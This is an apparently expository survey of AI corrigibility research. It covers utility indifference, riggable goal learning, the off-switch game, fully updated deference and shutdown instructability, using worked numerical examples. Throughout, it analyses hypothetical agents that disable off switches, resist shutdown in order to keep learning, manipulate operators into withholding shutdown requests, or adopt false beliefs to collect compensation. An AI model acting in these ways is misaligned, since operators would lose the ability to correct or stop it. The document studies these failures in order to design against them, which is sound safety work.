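Suppose that $u$ is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, while $v$ is 10 if it lands tails and 0 otherwise. The agent knows that its goal will change from $u$ to $v$ before the toss. If its estimates are accurate, the compensation is 5 − 5 = 0, and it expects a total of 5, all from $v$. If it first rewires itself to be certain of heads, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, and $v$ still averages 5. Before rewiring itself, the agent accurately expects a total of 15 from this plan, so it would give up as much as 10 in utility to acquire a false belief.

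The agent's incentive to distort its estimates has limits. It will have to use those estimates in later decisions, so it won't ruin them completely, and it has no reason to distort them unless a change of goal is coming.

Double indifference adds another correction, which applies when the agent changes its estimator, the procedure it uses to calculate expectations. Compensating for the entire effect of such a change would be a mistake, because the new estimator might be more accurate and the agent should want it for that reason. The correction therefore cancels only the gain that comes through later compensation. For a single change from estimator $i$ to estimator $j$, it is

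$$D = \mathbb{E}_i[C_i] - \mathbb{E}_i[C_j],$$

where $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the later compensation as each estimator would calculate it. In the coin example, $D$ is 0 − 10 = −10, so the agent expects 5 with or without the false belief.

The post's main result is that some agents don't need this correction. It calls a series of estimators sequentially unbiased if

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_j[X]\big] = \mathbb{E}_i[X]$$

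for every quantity $X$ and every later estimator $j$. This means that the agent never expects its later estimates to be higher or lower, on average, than its present ones. $D$ is then always zero, and ordinary compensation is enough. Updating on evidence by Bayes' rule satisfies the condition. If the agent in the example acquired a perfect predictor of the coin, its compensation would be 10 after a prediction of heads and −10 after a prediction of tails, for an average of 0. A compensated agent therefore can't profit from honest evidence, but only from changes to itself that it expects to be misleading. To apply the correction anyway, designers need a formula that covers every change of estimator the agent might make, and the post leaves open when the resulting sums converge.

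Hudson still lists belief manipulation as a fault of utility indifference and proposes a different remedy, the design that rewards each action as though the agent had refused any change to its goal. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which doesn't depend on what happens after the action. Designers can therefore give the reward as soon as the agent has chosen, leaving no later reward for it to inflate. But the design doesn't give the agent an incentive to learn which goal is right. If the original goal is a fixed half-and-half mixture of $u$ and $v$, an answer is worth 0, because the agent values its actions as though the mixture will never change.

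### Bets against a change of goal

In the discussion of double indifference, Jessica Taylor asked whether a compensated agent could still manage the news through a helper. In her example, an AI builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper receives 1 to 10 units of material, with each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the AI's goal from paperclips to staples, and then make 42 staples.

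If the helper never presses the button, the AI expects 5.5 paperclips. Suppose the AI instead builds a helper that presses the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. The AI then averages 8 paperclips when the button isn't pressed. When it is pressed, the result is 42 staples, which Taylor calculated that compensation would reduce to a score of 42 + 8 − 42 = 8. The AI would therefore score 8 overall.

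Armstrong blamed the confusion on sloppy definitions and clarified that $u \to u$ means someone pressed the button and the change of goal failed, which has a tiny probability. It doesn't cover cases where nobody pressed the button. A helper that has pressed the button has 3 units on average, so the compensation brings those cases to 3. The AI's score is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and it gains nothing from the scheme.

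Taylor accepted this and simplified the result: an AI that only builds a helper and then sleeps maximises $u$ as if the change of goal were certain to fail. The exchange ends with the observation that such an agent will bet at any odds that it will never maximise $v$, just as Armstrong's 2010 AI would bet on a failed detonation.

### Conditions for learning without steering

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asks how an agent could learn its goal without having a motive to influence what it learns. In the main example, "Cake or Death", an agent thinks baking cakes and causing deaths are equally likely to be the right goal. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is right.

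If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever it learns is right, so it should expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which makes the answer worth 0.5. But a common way of writing the formula makes the agent judge its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between the two possibilities. Asking then has an expected utility of only 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

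Correcting the formula does not solve a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake and scores 1, while not asking scores 1.5 because the agent's values stay divided until it hears the answer. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to avoid hearing an answer it can already predict. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead have an incentive to ask.

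Armstrong compares this with ordinary belief. A Bayesian who knows what its future probability will be should adopt that probability now. The same principle for values, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that no action change the expected probability that a goal is right:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(u \text{ is right} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is right}) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will learn whether cake or death is easier before it acts. Without further advice, it makes three of the easier option and has an expected utility of 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to tell it that the harder option is right, its expected utility falls to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires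 the equality to hold conditional on every fact $h$, such as "death is easy".

In the earlier example, an agent that met the stronger condition would give up 4 for an honest answer and nothing for a forged one. To build it, designers would need to specify how likely each goal is to be right in every possible world, so that the equality holds for every fact. Armstrong doesn't know how to do this, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

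The paper therefore uses compensation instead, extending it from shutdown to any permitted change of goal. Like an agent compensated for shutdown, the resulting agent expects neither to gain nor to lose from the change, and it plans as if it will keep its current goal. If it could raise $u$ by 3 now or by 4 after the change, it would wait, but after the change it would no longer care about $u$ and so would never take the opportunity.

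Designers could add a separate preference for learning about values. Armstrong thinks this may make sense early in an agent's development, and that its side effects would be easier to measure against a neutral background. But the agent would then try to avoid some kinds of learning, such as hearing from someone whose views might unsettle what it had already learned.

### The argument for ordinary uncertainty

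Armstrong had set out the same scheme in an earlier post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, where commenters questioned whether it amounted to learning at all. One complained that the AI holds still "while values are force-fed to it". Another noticed that an agent certain to adopt a new goal tomorrow still acts on the old one today, which conservation of expected ethics would rule out. Armstrong agreed and said that the scheme achieved only the weaker condition that the agent doesn't care about changes to its values.

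A third commenter saw no reason to abandon ordinary Bayesian uncertainty. An agent with beliefs about what is really valuable can't change those facts by manipulating the evidence, and it values information correctly. Armstrong's scheme gives up this well-understood approach and introduces new problems.

Someone replied that this could go disastrously wrong. If the AI considers something bad only when a human says so, killing everyone would stop it from ever concluding that anything is bad. The commenter answered that even a simple model could treat people's statements as effects of what they want, so a statement made under pressure would not count as evidence of their wishes.

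Another commenter also thought of the true utility function as a fact to discover, and thought it would be pointless for an AI to tamper with the evidence about it. The reply was that this is true only if the AI can't affect whatever defines the function. Nobody yet knows how to define such a thing for a young AI. It is easier to define the function by an input field that the programmers control, but the AI can affect that field too. Compensation gives this simple design some of the good behaviour of a more sophisticated one.

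This is a reasonable defence of using compensation temporarily. However, a young AI also has the most to learn about its goals, and compensation makes it indifferent to learning about them.

### Sorting worlds by what people would have chosen

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* tries to preserve the incentive to learn. The designers choose a default action, written ∅, such as doing nothing. The agent then divides the possible worlds according to which goal people would have chosen if it had taken that action. It scores an action $a$ by

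$$E_s(a) = P(u \mid \varnothing)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,u}[u \mid a] + P(v \mid \varnothing)\,\mathbb{E}_{\varnothing,v}[v \mid a].$$

The subscript $\varnothing,u$ means that everything the agent's action can't influence has the probabilities it would have if the agent had taken the default action and people had then chosen $u$. The agent can change what people actually choose, but it can't change the weights in the formula.

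In the post's example, an AI has a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. People are equally likely to choose $u$ or $v$, but the AI could force their choice. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the chosen utility to 1. Otherwise $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 0.5. If the AI doesn't interfere, the chosen utility averages 0.1 when people choose $u$ and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose $v$, for a score of 0.325.

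Now suppose the AI arranges for people to choose $u$ exactly when the ticket wins. A correction that raised $v$ to the value of $u$ whenever people chose $u$ would give the AI a score of 1. The stratified score falls instead, because in worlds where people would have chosen $v$, a winning ticket now benefits $u$ and leaves $v$ at 0.5. The average score in those worlds drops to 0.5. The overall score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the AI does not interfere with the choice.

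In the earlier example with the hedge, an honest answer about what the operator would have chosen is again worth 4. A forged answer of "$u$" has negative value because it would make the agent's later self pursue $u$, which is right in only half of the worlds. The agent would then expect 5 instead of the 6 it gets from hedging.

The agent has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism through which people choose its goal, since it cares only about what they would have chosen. Taylor applied this to shutdown with an example in which patient people never shut down an AI that does nothing, while impatient people do. The agent will try to find out which kind of people it is dealing with, and will shut down only if they are impatient. As under the policy counterfactual, it may ignore patient people who press the button because of something it did. Armstrong confirmed that the design worked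 this way.

Stratified indifference also depends on the designers' choice of default action and on a causal model that separates what the agent's action can influence from what it can't.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues generalized the problem in 2020. In their model, a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after every complete history $h$ of actions and observations. They extended Armstrong and O'Rourke's earlier idea of an unriggable event to the whole learning process. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's expected final reward function, averaged over histories, is the same under every policy.

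The stronger property is uninfluenceability. Let $\mu$ be the environment, meaning the unknown facts that determine what the agent will observe. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions given $\mu$ alone, and the agent learns its reward only by learning about $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Learning a goal is then the same as learning a fact, so Good's theorem applies to it as long as getting the answer doesn't otherwise change the outcome.

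In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, which gives a reward of 1. The child adopts the first answer it hears. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but the child can still influence its goal by choosing whom to ask. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine its career by choosing whom to ask.

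A riggable agent may choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the banker and doctor rewards by 1 each. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would give it 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

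The test takes place in a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Every step lowers the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two goals. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent has the goal it would have learned under a default policy of going to the mother, whose answer counts as correct in the experiment.

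| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer an independent coin toss | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

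In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its goal doesn't change until it hears her, so it gives up 0.4 in extra steps to hear an answer it already knows. In the second case, hearing the answer would lower its expected reward from 5 to 1, not counting the steps, so it would give up as much as 4 to avoid asking. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although only the mother's answer is correct. The counterfactual agent makes none of these mistakes. It goes straight to the right object when it already knows what the mother would say. Otherwise it asks her, or asks the father, who is closer, if he is certain to give the same answer.

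### What designers must settle in advance

The counterfactual construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from this about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. To use the construction, designers need a default policy, a prior over environments and a learning process worth imitating. They must also define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for the agent to apply them to the world.

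Uninfluenceability alone does not guarantee sensible goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This includes the process of the chess player who arranges to be rewarded for losing. In the uninfluenceable version, the rule $\eta$ builds the manipulation into the agent's goals. Designers therefore have to check what $\eta$ rewards, as well as whether the agent can influence it.

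An algebraic repair has a similar problem. Suppose one action sets the goal to $u$, while another sets it to $u$ or $v$ by a coin toss. With the first action as the default, the repair adds $(u-v)/2$ to the goal that results from the toss. The possible goals become $\tfrac{3}{2}u - \tfrac{1}{2}v$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v$, which average to $u$, so the process is unriggable. With the payoffs of 10, 0 and 6, the agent gets 15 from the first goal and 6 from the second. It expects 10.5 if it tosses the coin and 10 if it doesn't, so it still has a small incentive to learn. But the first goal also rewards the agent for reducing $v$, which neither of the original goals did.

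Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation for corrigibility, because operators want to correct an agent when they discover something its designers did not anticipate. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and to change later.

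## Treating the press as evidence about what the operator wants

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process treats its goal as a fact that it can discover but can't change. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the main alternative to indifference, that fact is what the operator wants. The agent and the operator both try to maximise the operator's utility function, but only the operator knows it, so the agent has to infer it from what the operator does. If the operator presses the shutdown button, that is evidence that carrying on would have been bad by the agent's own objective, so the agent needs no compensation for the press.

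The Arbital commenter who objected that indifference only treats symptoms suggested two alternatives. One was a principled treatment of uncertainty about values, including the value of information. The other was to have the AI adopt its users' preferences about when to shut it down. The commenter expected both to work if researchers could solve the rest of the control problem.

### The off-switch game

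*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the idea to one decision. The agent has a plan worth $U$ to the operator. The operator knows $U$, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can carry out the plan without asking, disabling its off switch if necessary, and get $U$. It can switch itself off and get 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait. A rational operator allows the plan if $U$ is positive and stops the agent if $U$ is negative, so waiting yields $\max(U,0)$.

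The agent's incentive to wait is the difference between what it expects from waiting and what it expects from the better of the other two moves:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

$\Delta$ is the value of the information in the operator's decision, which reveals whether $U$ is positive. By Good's theorem, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is zero only if the operator's decision could never improve on the agent's own choice.

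Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. At $p = 0.6$, acting alone yields an expected 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the operator stops the plan whenever it is bad, so the veto is worth 4. An accurate forecast of the press would also be worth 4 to an agent that couldn't wait for the veto. The indifferent agents in the workshop would not give up anything for one.

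The agent also has a reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose, as in the workshop, that the stop routine is faulty with probability 0.3 and a repair lowers utility by 1. If the routine is faulty, a bad plan goes ahead despite the veto. At $p = 0.6$, the agent expects 6 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 4.8 without a repair and 5 with one. If it tests the routine first and repairs it only if it is faulty, it expects 6 − 0.3 = 5.7, so the test is worth 0.7.

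| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting alone | Value with a reliable veto | Worth of the veto | Worth of the stop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both amounts fall as the agent becomes more confident. Above 90 percent confidence, it wouldn't repair even a fault it knew about, because a broken veto would reduce its payoff by less than 1 on average. Designers can't avoid this by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the agent less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

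### Operators who make mistakes

The agent defers because the operator's decision depends on $U$. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would yield a mixture of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues, since designers can at best hope for an agent that is indifferent to waiting.

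Real operators judge better than a lightning strike would, but not perfectly. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever the plan is worth. In the example, waiting then yields $10(p - e)$. With $e = 0.1$, the veto is worth 3 at $p = 0.6$, but −0.5 at $p = 0.95$, so in the second case the agent disables the switch. The agent waits only if the operator makes mistakes less often than the agent would by following its own best guess.

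Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse an operator who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the operator allows a plan worth $U$, and suppose the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the operator overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if overrides were as random as lightning. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the operator reliably distinguishes good plans from bad ones. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is in the opposite position. It is nearly certain what it should do, and its passenger is a poor judge of driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

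An agent that is certain of $U$ will wait only for an operator who never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result in a game where the human first sends the agent a signal about their preferences. If the human is boundedly rational, an agent that is certain of those preferences will disable its off switch.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied repeated orders instead of a single veto. The operator orders an action at each step, and the agent either obeys or does what it thinks the operator would prefer. They prove that the best agent obeys every order if and only if the operator is perfectly rational. In their simulations, with ten actions to choose from and an operator who sometimes orders the wrong one, the agent became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that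 were best for the operator. Milli and colleagues count this selective obedience as an advantage of autonomy, since an agent that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders. But it is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to stop an agent that is wrong about its own competence.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the operator is the agent's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the operator makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, so waiting yields 5. If the agent can instead disable the switch and find out whether the plan is good, at a loss of 0.5, it expects 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside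 calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. It starts to optimise the first, sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button, and concludes that the second or third must be right. Its best compromise between those two would score 4 under either. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right one less efficiently than an AI could, but will still score 6, so of these options the AI prefers to shut down.

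The AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimise that one. If this would score 10, the AI would give up as much as 4 to stay on and learn. The same uncertainty that made it willing to defer also makes information valuable enough to justify resisting shutdown. Compensated agents have almost the opposite fault, since they accept correction but give up nothing to learn which goal is right.

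Arbital argues that making the uncertainty impossible to resolve fails too. The AI defers only if it believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If no observation could help, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and act as though that average were its fixed goal. An AI that can foresee what it will eventually conclude may also start to resist before it has learned anything. The AI would also resist programmers who tried to change its learning rule, just as an AI with a fixed goal would resist a change to that goal.

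Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes Arbital's argument as MIRI's response to the research agenda of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Defenders of that agenda reply that an agent with correct values and beliefs needs less correction. In the last row of the table above, the veto is worth nothing to either the agent or the operator, because the plan is certain to be good. If the agent started with some probability on the operator's true utility function and learned properly from the evidence, its refusal to shut down would be what the operator would want on reflection. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling.

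Arbital agrees with this reply that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. But it says nobody knew how to write one. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the learning can go wrong, and a shutdown button is most useful when it has gone wrong. An agent that is 95 percent sure of a bad plan values the veto at 0.5, the same as an agent that is 95 percent sure of a good one.

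### Errors that no press can correct

Carey built a series of small games to show what happens when the agent's model is wrong. In the first, an AI chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is the operator's preference and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky path is slightly better if $\theta$ is 0 but loses 50 if $\theta$ is 1. The AI hears the operator's recommendation before it chooses.

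In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes the risky path is worth $2 + 52\theta$. It values that path at either 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe path. The recommendation still reveals $\theta$, but has no value to the AI because it can't change the AI's choice. The operator loses 50 whenever the AI is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which happens 5 percent of the time. These cases lower the average utility by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the operator recommends.

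Carey then puts a shutdown button on the risky path. The faulty AI ignores it, because it treats an instruction to shut down as only more evidence about $\theta$. Hard-coding the AI to obey the button works better. The operator recommends the safe path and presses the button if the AI takes the risky one anyway. This yields 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the button, the faulty AI takes it, and the expected loss is again 2.5. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because sound and faulty AIs both shut down and the game is worth 0. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problems as the sign error.

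Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent's model is wrong. An agent is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the operator cares about, and more obedient if its model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend richer models and a check for missing features. An agent that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the preferences that make the operator's orders most probable, should almost always obey the first order it hears. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should defer.

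Another version of this check has the agent obey for an initial period and defer permanently if its model predicts the orders badly. Carey describes an error that this version would miss. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The operator always chooses the good action, so the agent's predictions all look correct to it, but after the trial period it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown instructions, and the check won't detect the problem.

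### Two models of one operator

The agent can also be wrong about how the operator's words relate to the operator's wishes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which the operator wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2 and equally likely. The operator reports this preference accurately unless the agent manipulates them. In one model of the operator, manipulation raises the report by 1, with 2 becoming 0. In the other, it distorts the report differently. (The text describes the second operator as accurate even under manipulation, but the policy it gives for that case, adding 1 to the report, fits an operator whose report rises by 2.)

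An agent that trusts the first model manipulates the operator and then reverses the distortion to recover the true preference, expecting to get more than 2/3. If the second model is correct, it gets −2/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. An agent that trusts the second model makes the corresponding mistake if the first is correct. Leaving the operator alone and doing what they ask yields 2/3 under either model.

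An agent that values the operator's answer only as information will manipulate the operator for any small gain, because a distorted report it can decode is worth exactly as much to it as an honest one. The obedient policy is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's theory of what manipulation does.

Carey and Everitt also list conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it should. The agent must know the operator's values from its observations and be able to control its own shutdown. The operator must never request a shutdown that isn't needed, and the agent must know everything the operator observes.

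### Private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent and the operator each know something the other doesn't. In its model, the agent has exactly the operator's goals, and the operator is perfectly rational.

In the File Deletion Game, the operator's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the operator knows which. The agent has code that is compatible with one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

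| Operator's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the operator learns nothing about the code from being asked. An operator with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The agent does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code then averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Only an operator with version 2.0 agrees to modern code, which averages 5/2. The overall average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play. The agent bypasses the off switch half the time, even though this sometimes means running legacy code on a version 2.0 machine whose operator would have refused it.

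If the agent could tell the operator which code it had, the operator would run the code only when it was compatible. The average payoff would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the agent would give up as much as 1/4 to be able to do this. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing anything. The same is true of an agent whose observations add nothing to what the operator already knows. If the operator's observations add nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to ask.

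Between these extremes, informing the operator can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three equally likely versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), type A code is worth 1, −2 and 3, and type B code is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the operator can see only the first digit of the version, the agent does best to ask about both types, for an average of 1. If the operator can see the full version number, asking about both types averages 7/6, but running type A code without asking and asking only about type B averages 4/3, so the agent stops asking about type A. When the agent asks only about type B, the operator can infer from the question which type of code the agent has, and an operator who sees the full version number can make more use of that information.

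Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the agent can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Their model also assumes that asking doesn't lower the agent's utility, and they cite earlier work showing that the original result depends on this assumption. In the first table, an agent that was 95 percent sure of its plan wouldn't ask if asking lowered its utility by more than 0.5.

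### What goes wrong without a correct model

A deferring agent with the right model of the operator does better in the fire example from the discussion of causal indifference. It treats the press as evidence of fire and inspects, whereas the causally indifferent agent leaves the probability of fire at 0.01 and doesn't inspect.

But if the deferring agent wrongly believed that the operator pressed the button at random, it too would leave the probability at 0.01. It might also keep working, since a random press is no reason to stop. The indifferent agent learns nothing from why the operator pressed the button, but a mistake about those reasons can't keep it from shutting down, because a press makes it pursue U_S whatever it believes.

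One response is to stop relying on the agent's uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Nayebi's lexicographic utility framework, which ranks some objectives strictly above others, provably meets corrigibility criteria without requiring it.

Carey would keep value learning but add a shutdown module that overrides the agent on command and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify. The agent would have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function, prior or list of available actions were wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible within CIRL but left its design open. A compensated agent wouldn't meet the specification, because it wouldn't give up anything to keep its stop routine working.

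## Whether the agent keeps its operator informed

A shutdown module like the one Carey proposed would carry out the operator's shutdown command even if the agent's reward function were wrong. But the operator has to know when to give the command, and the agent can often influence what the operator knows. Carey and Everitt include what the operator knows in their definition of a controllable agent, and then check the indifference methods against that definition.

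### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the model, the agent makes a first move, the operator requests a shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't ($H=1$), and the agent moves again. The variable $S$ is 0 if the agent and every subagent it has built have shut down. The operator's own utility is $U$, which may differ from both $U_N$ and $U_S$. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

**Obedience** requires that

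$$P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1.$$

If something forced a shutdown request, the agent would certainly shut down. Because this condition uses do(), it covers even requests that the operator would never make. A weaker version covers only requests that can occur.

**Vigilance** is a condition on the operator, which the agent must ensure with probability 1. Write $o_H$ for everything the operator can observe, and $U_{S=0}$ for the operator's utility if the agent is shut down. Then

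$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid o_H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o_H] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

A vigilant operator requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. An operator who always requests a shutdown meets this definition. More information lets the operator stay vigilant while making fewer requests.

**Caution** requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0,$$

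where 0 is a neutral outcome. Without this condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant operator would have no reason to stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the operator with negative expected utility. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the operator requests a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The operator therefore does at least as well as with an immediate shutdown, and caution guarantees that an immediate shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0.

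The main example is a chatbot that half its users like. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them averages 1/2. Another chatbot manipulates users into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It also averages 1/2, despite disobeying them. If users came to care only about being obeyed, this second chatbot would score −1, while a shutdown would score 0.

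*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls shutdown instructability stronger and more nuanced than the paper's own definition. That definition allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or improperly influence the decision, as long as it shuts down later. Shutdown instructability still permits some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer and manipulates its operator into giving it more computing power. The operator is better off overall, so vigilance doesn't require a shutdown.

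### What the indifference guarantees assume

Carey and Everitt then ask when the two main indifference methods produce a shutdown instructable agent. Under utility indifference, the agent prepares only for being left on, while under Taylor's causal indifference it prepares for both instructions. For both methods, they set $U_S$ to $-k$ if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds, with $k$ large enough that the agent never gains by disobeying.

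The difference in preparation affects what each guarantee has to assume about obedience. Proposition 16, on utility indifference, has to assume that the agent will still be able to obey after whatever first move it prefers, because the agent would give up nothing to keep its subagents obedient. The proposition also assumes that both instructions always have some chance of occurring and that every policy is cautious, yet it guarantees only the weaker form of obedience. Proposition 17, on causal indifference, guarantees full obedience assuming only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent will give up U_N to follow it.

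Both propositions assume that the agent's preferred policy leaves the operator vigilant. Proposition 17 likewise assumes caution. The proofs derive obedience from the large penalty, but they can't derive vigilance from either objective, because U_N and U_S don't measure what the operator knows and both methods remove the agent's incentive to influence the request. Whether the operator stays vigilant therefore depends on what else the agent gains or loses from how it treats the operator.

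### Example 25

This assumption fails in Carey and Everitt's Example 25. An operator is equally likely to want the agent to continue or to stop, and normally requests what they want. But the agent can first manipulate the operator, who may then not request a shutdown even when they want one.

Suppose continuing is worth 3 to an operator who wants it and −4 to one who doesn't, a shutdown is worth 0, and manipulation makes the request a coin toss unrelated to what the operator wants. (The equations printed with the example in Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, don't give the stated result, but these values do, and they fit the description.) If the agent leaves the operator alone, it continues only when the operator wants it to, for an average of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it manipulates the operator and then obeys, there are four equally likely cases, and the average is

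$$\tfrac14(3 + 0 - 4 + 0) = -\tfrac14.$$

The operator would do better to shut the agent down immediately and get 0.

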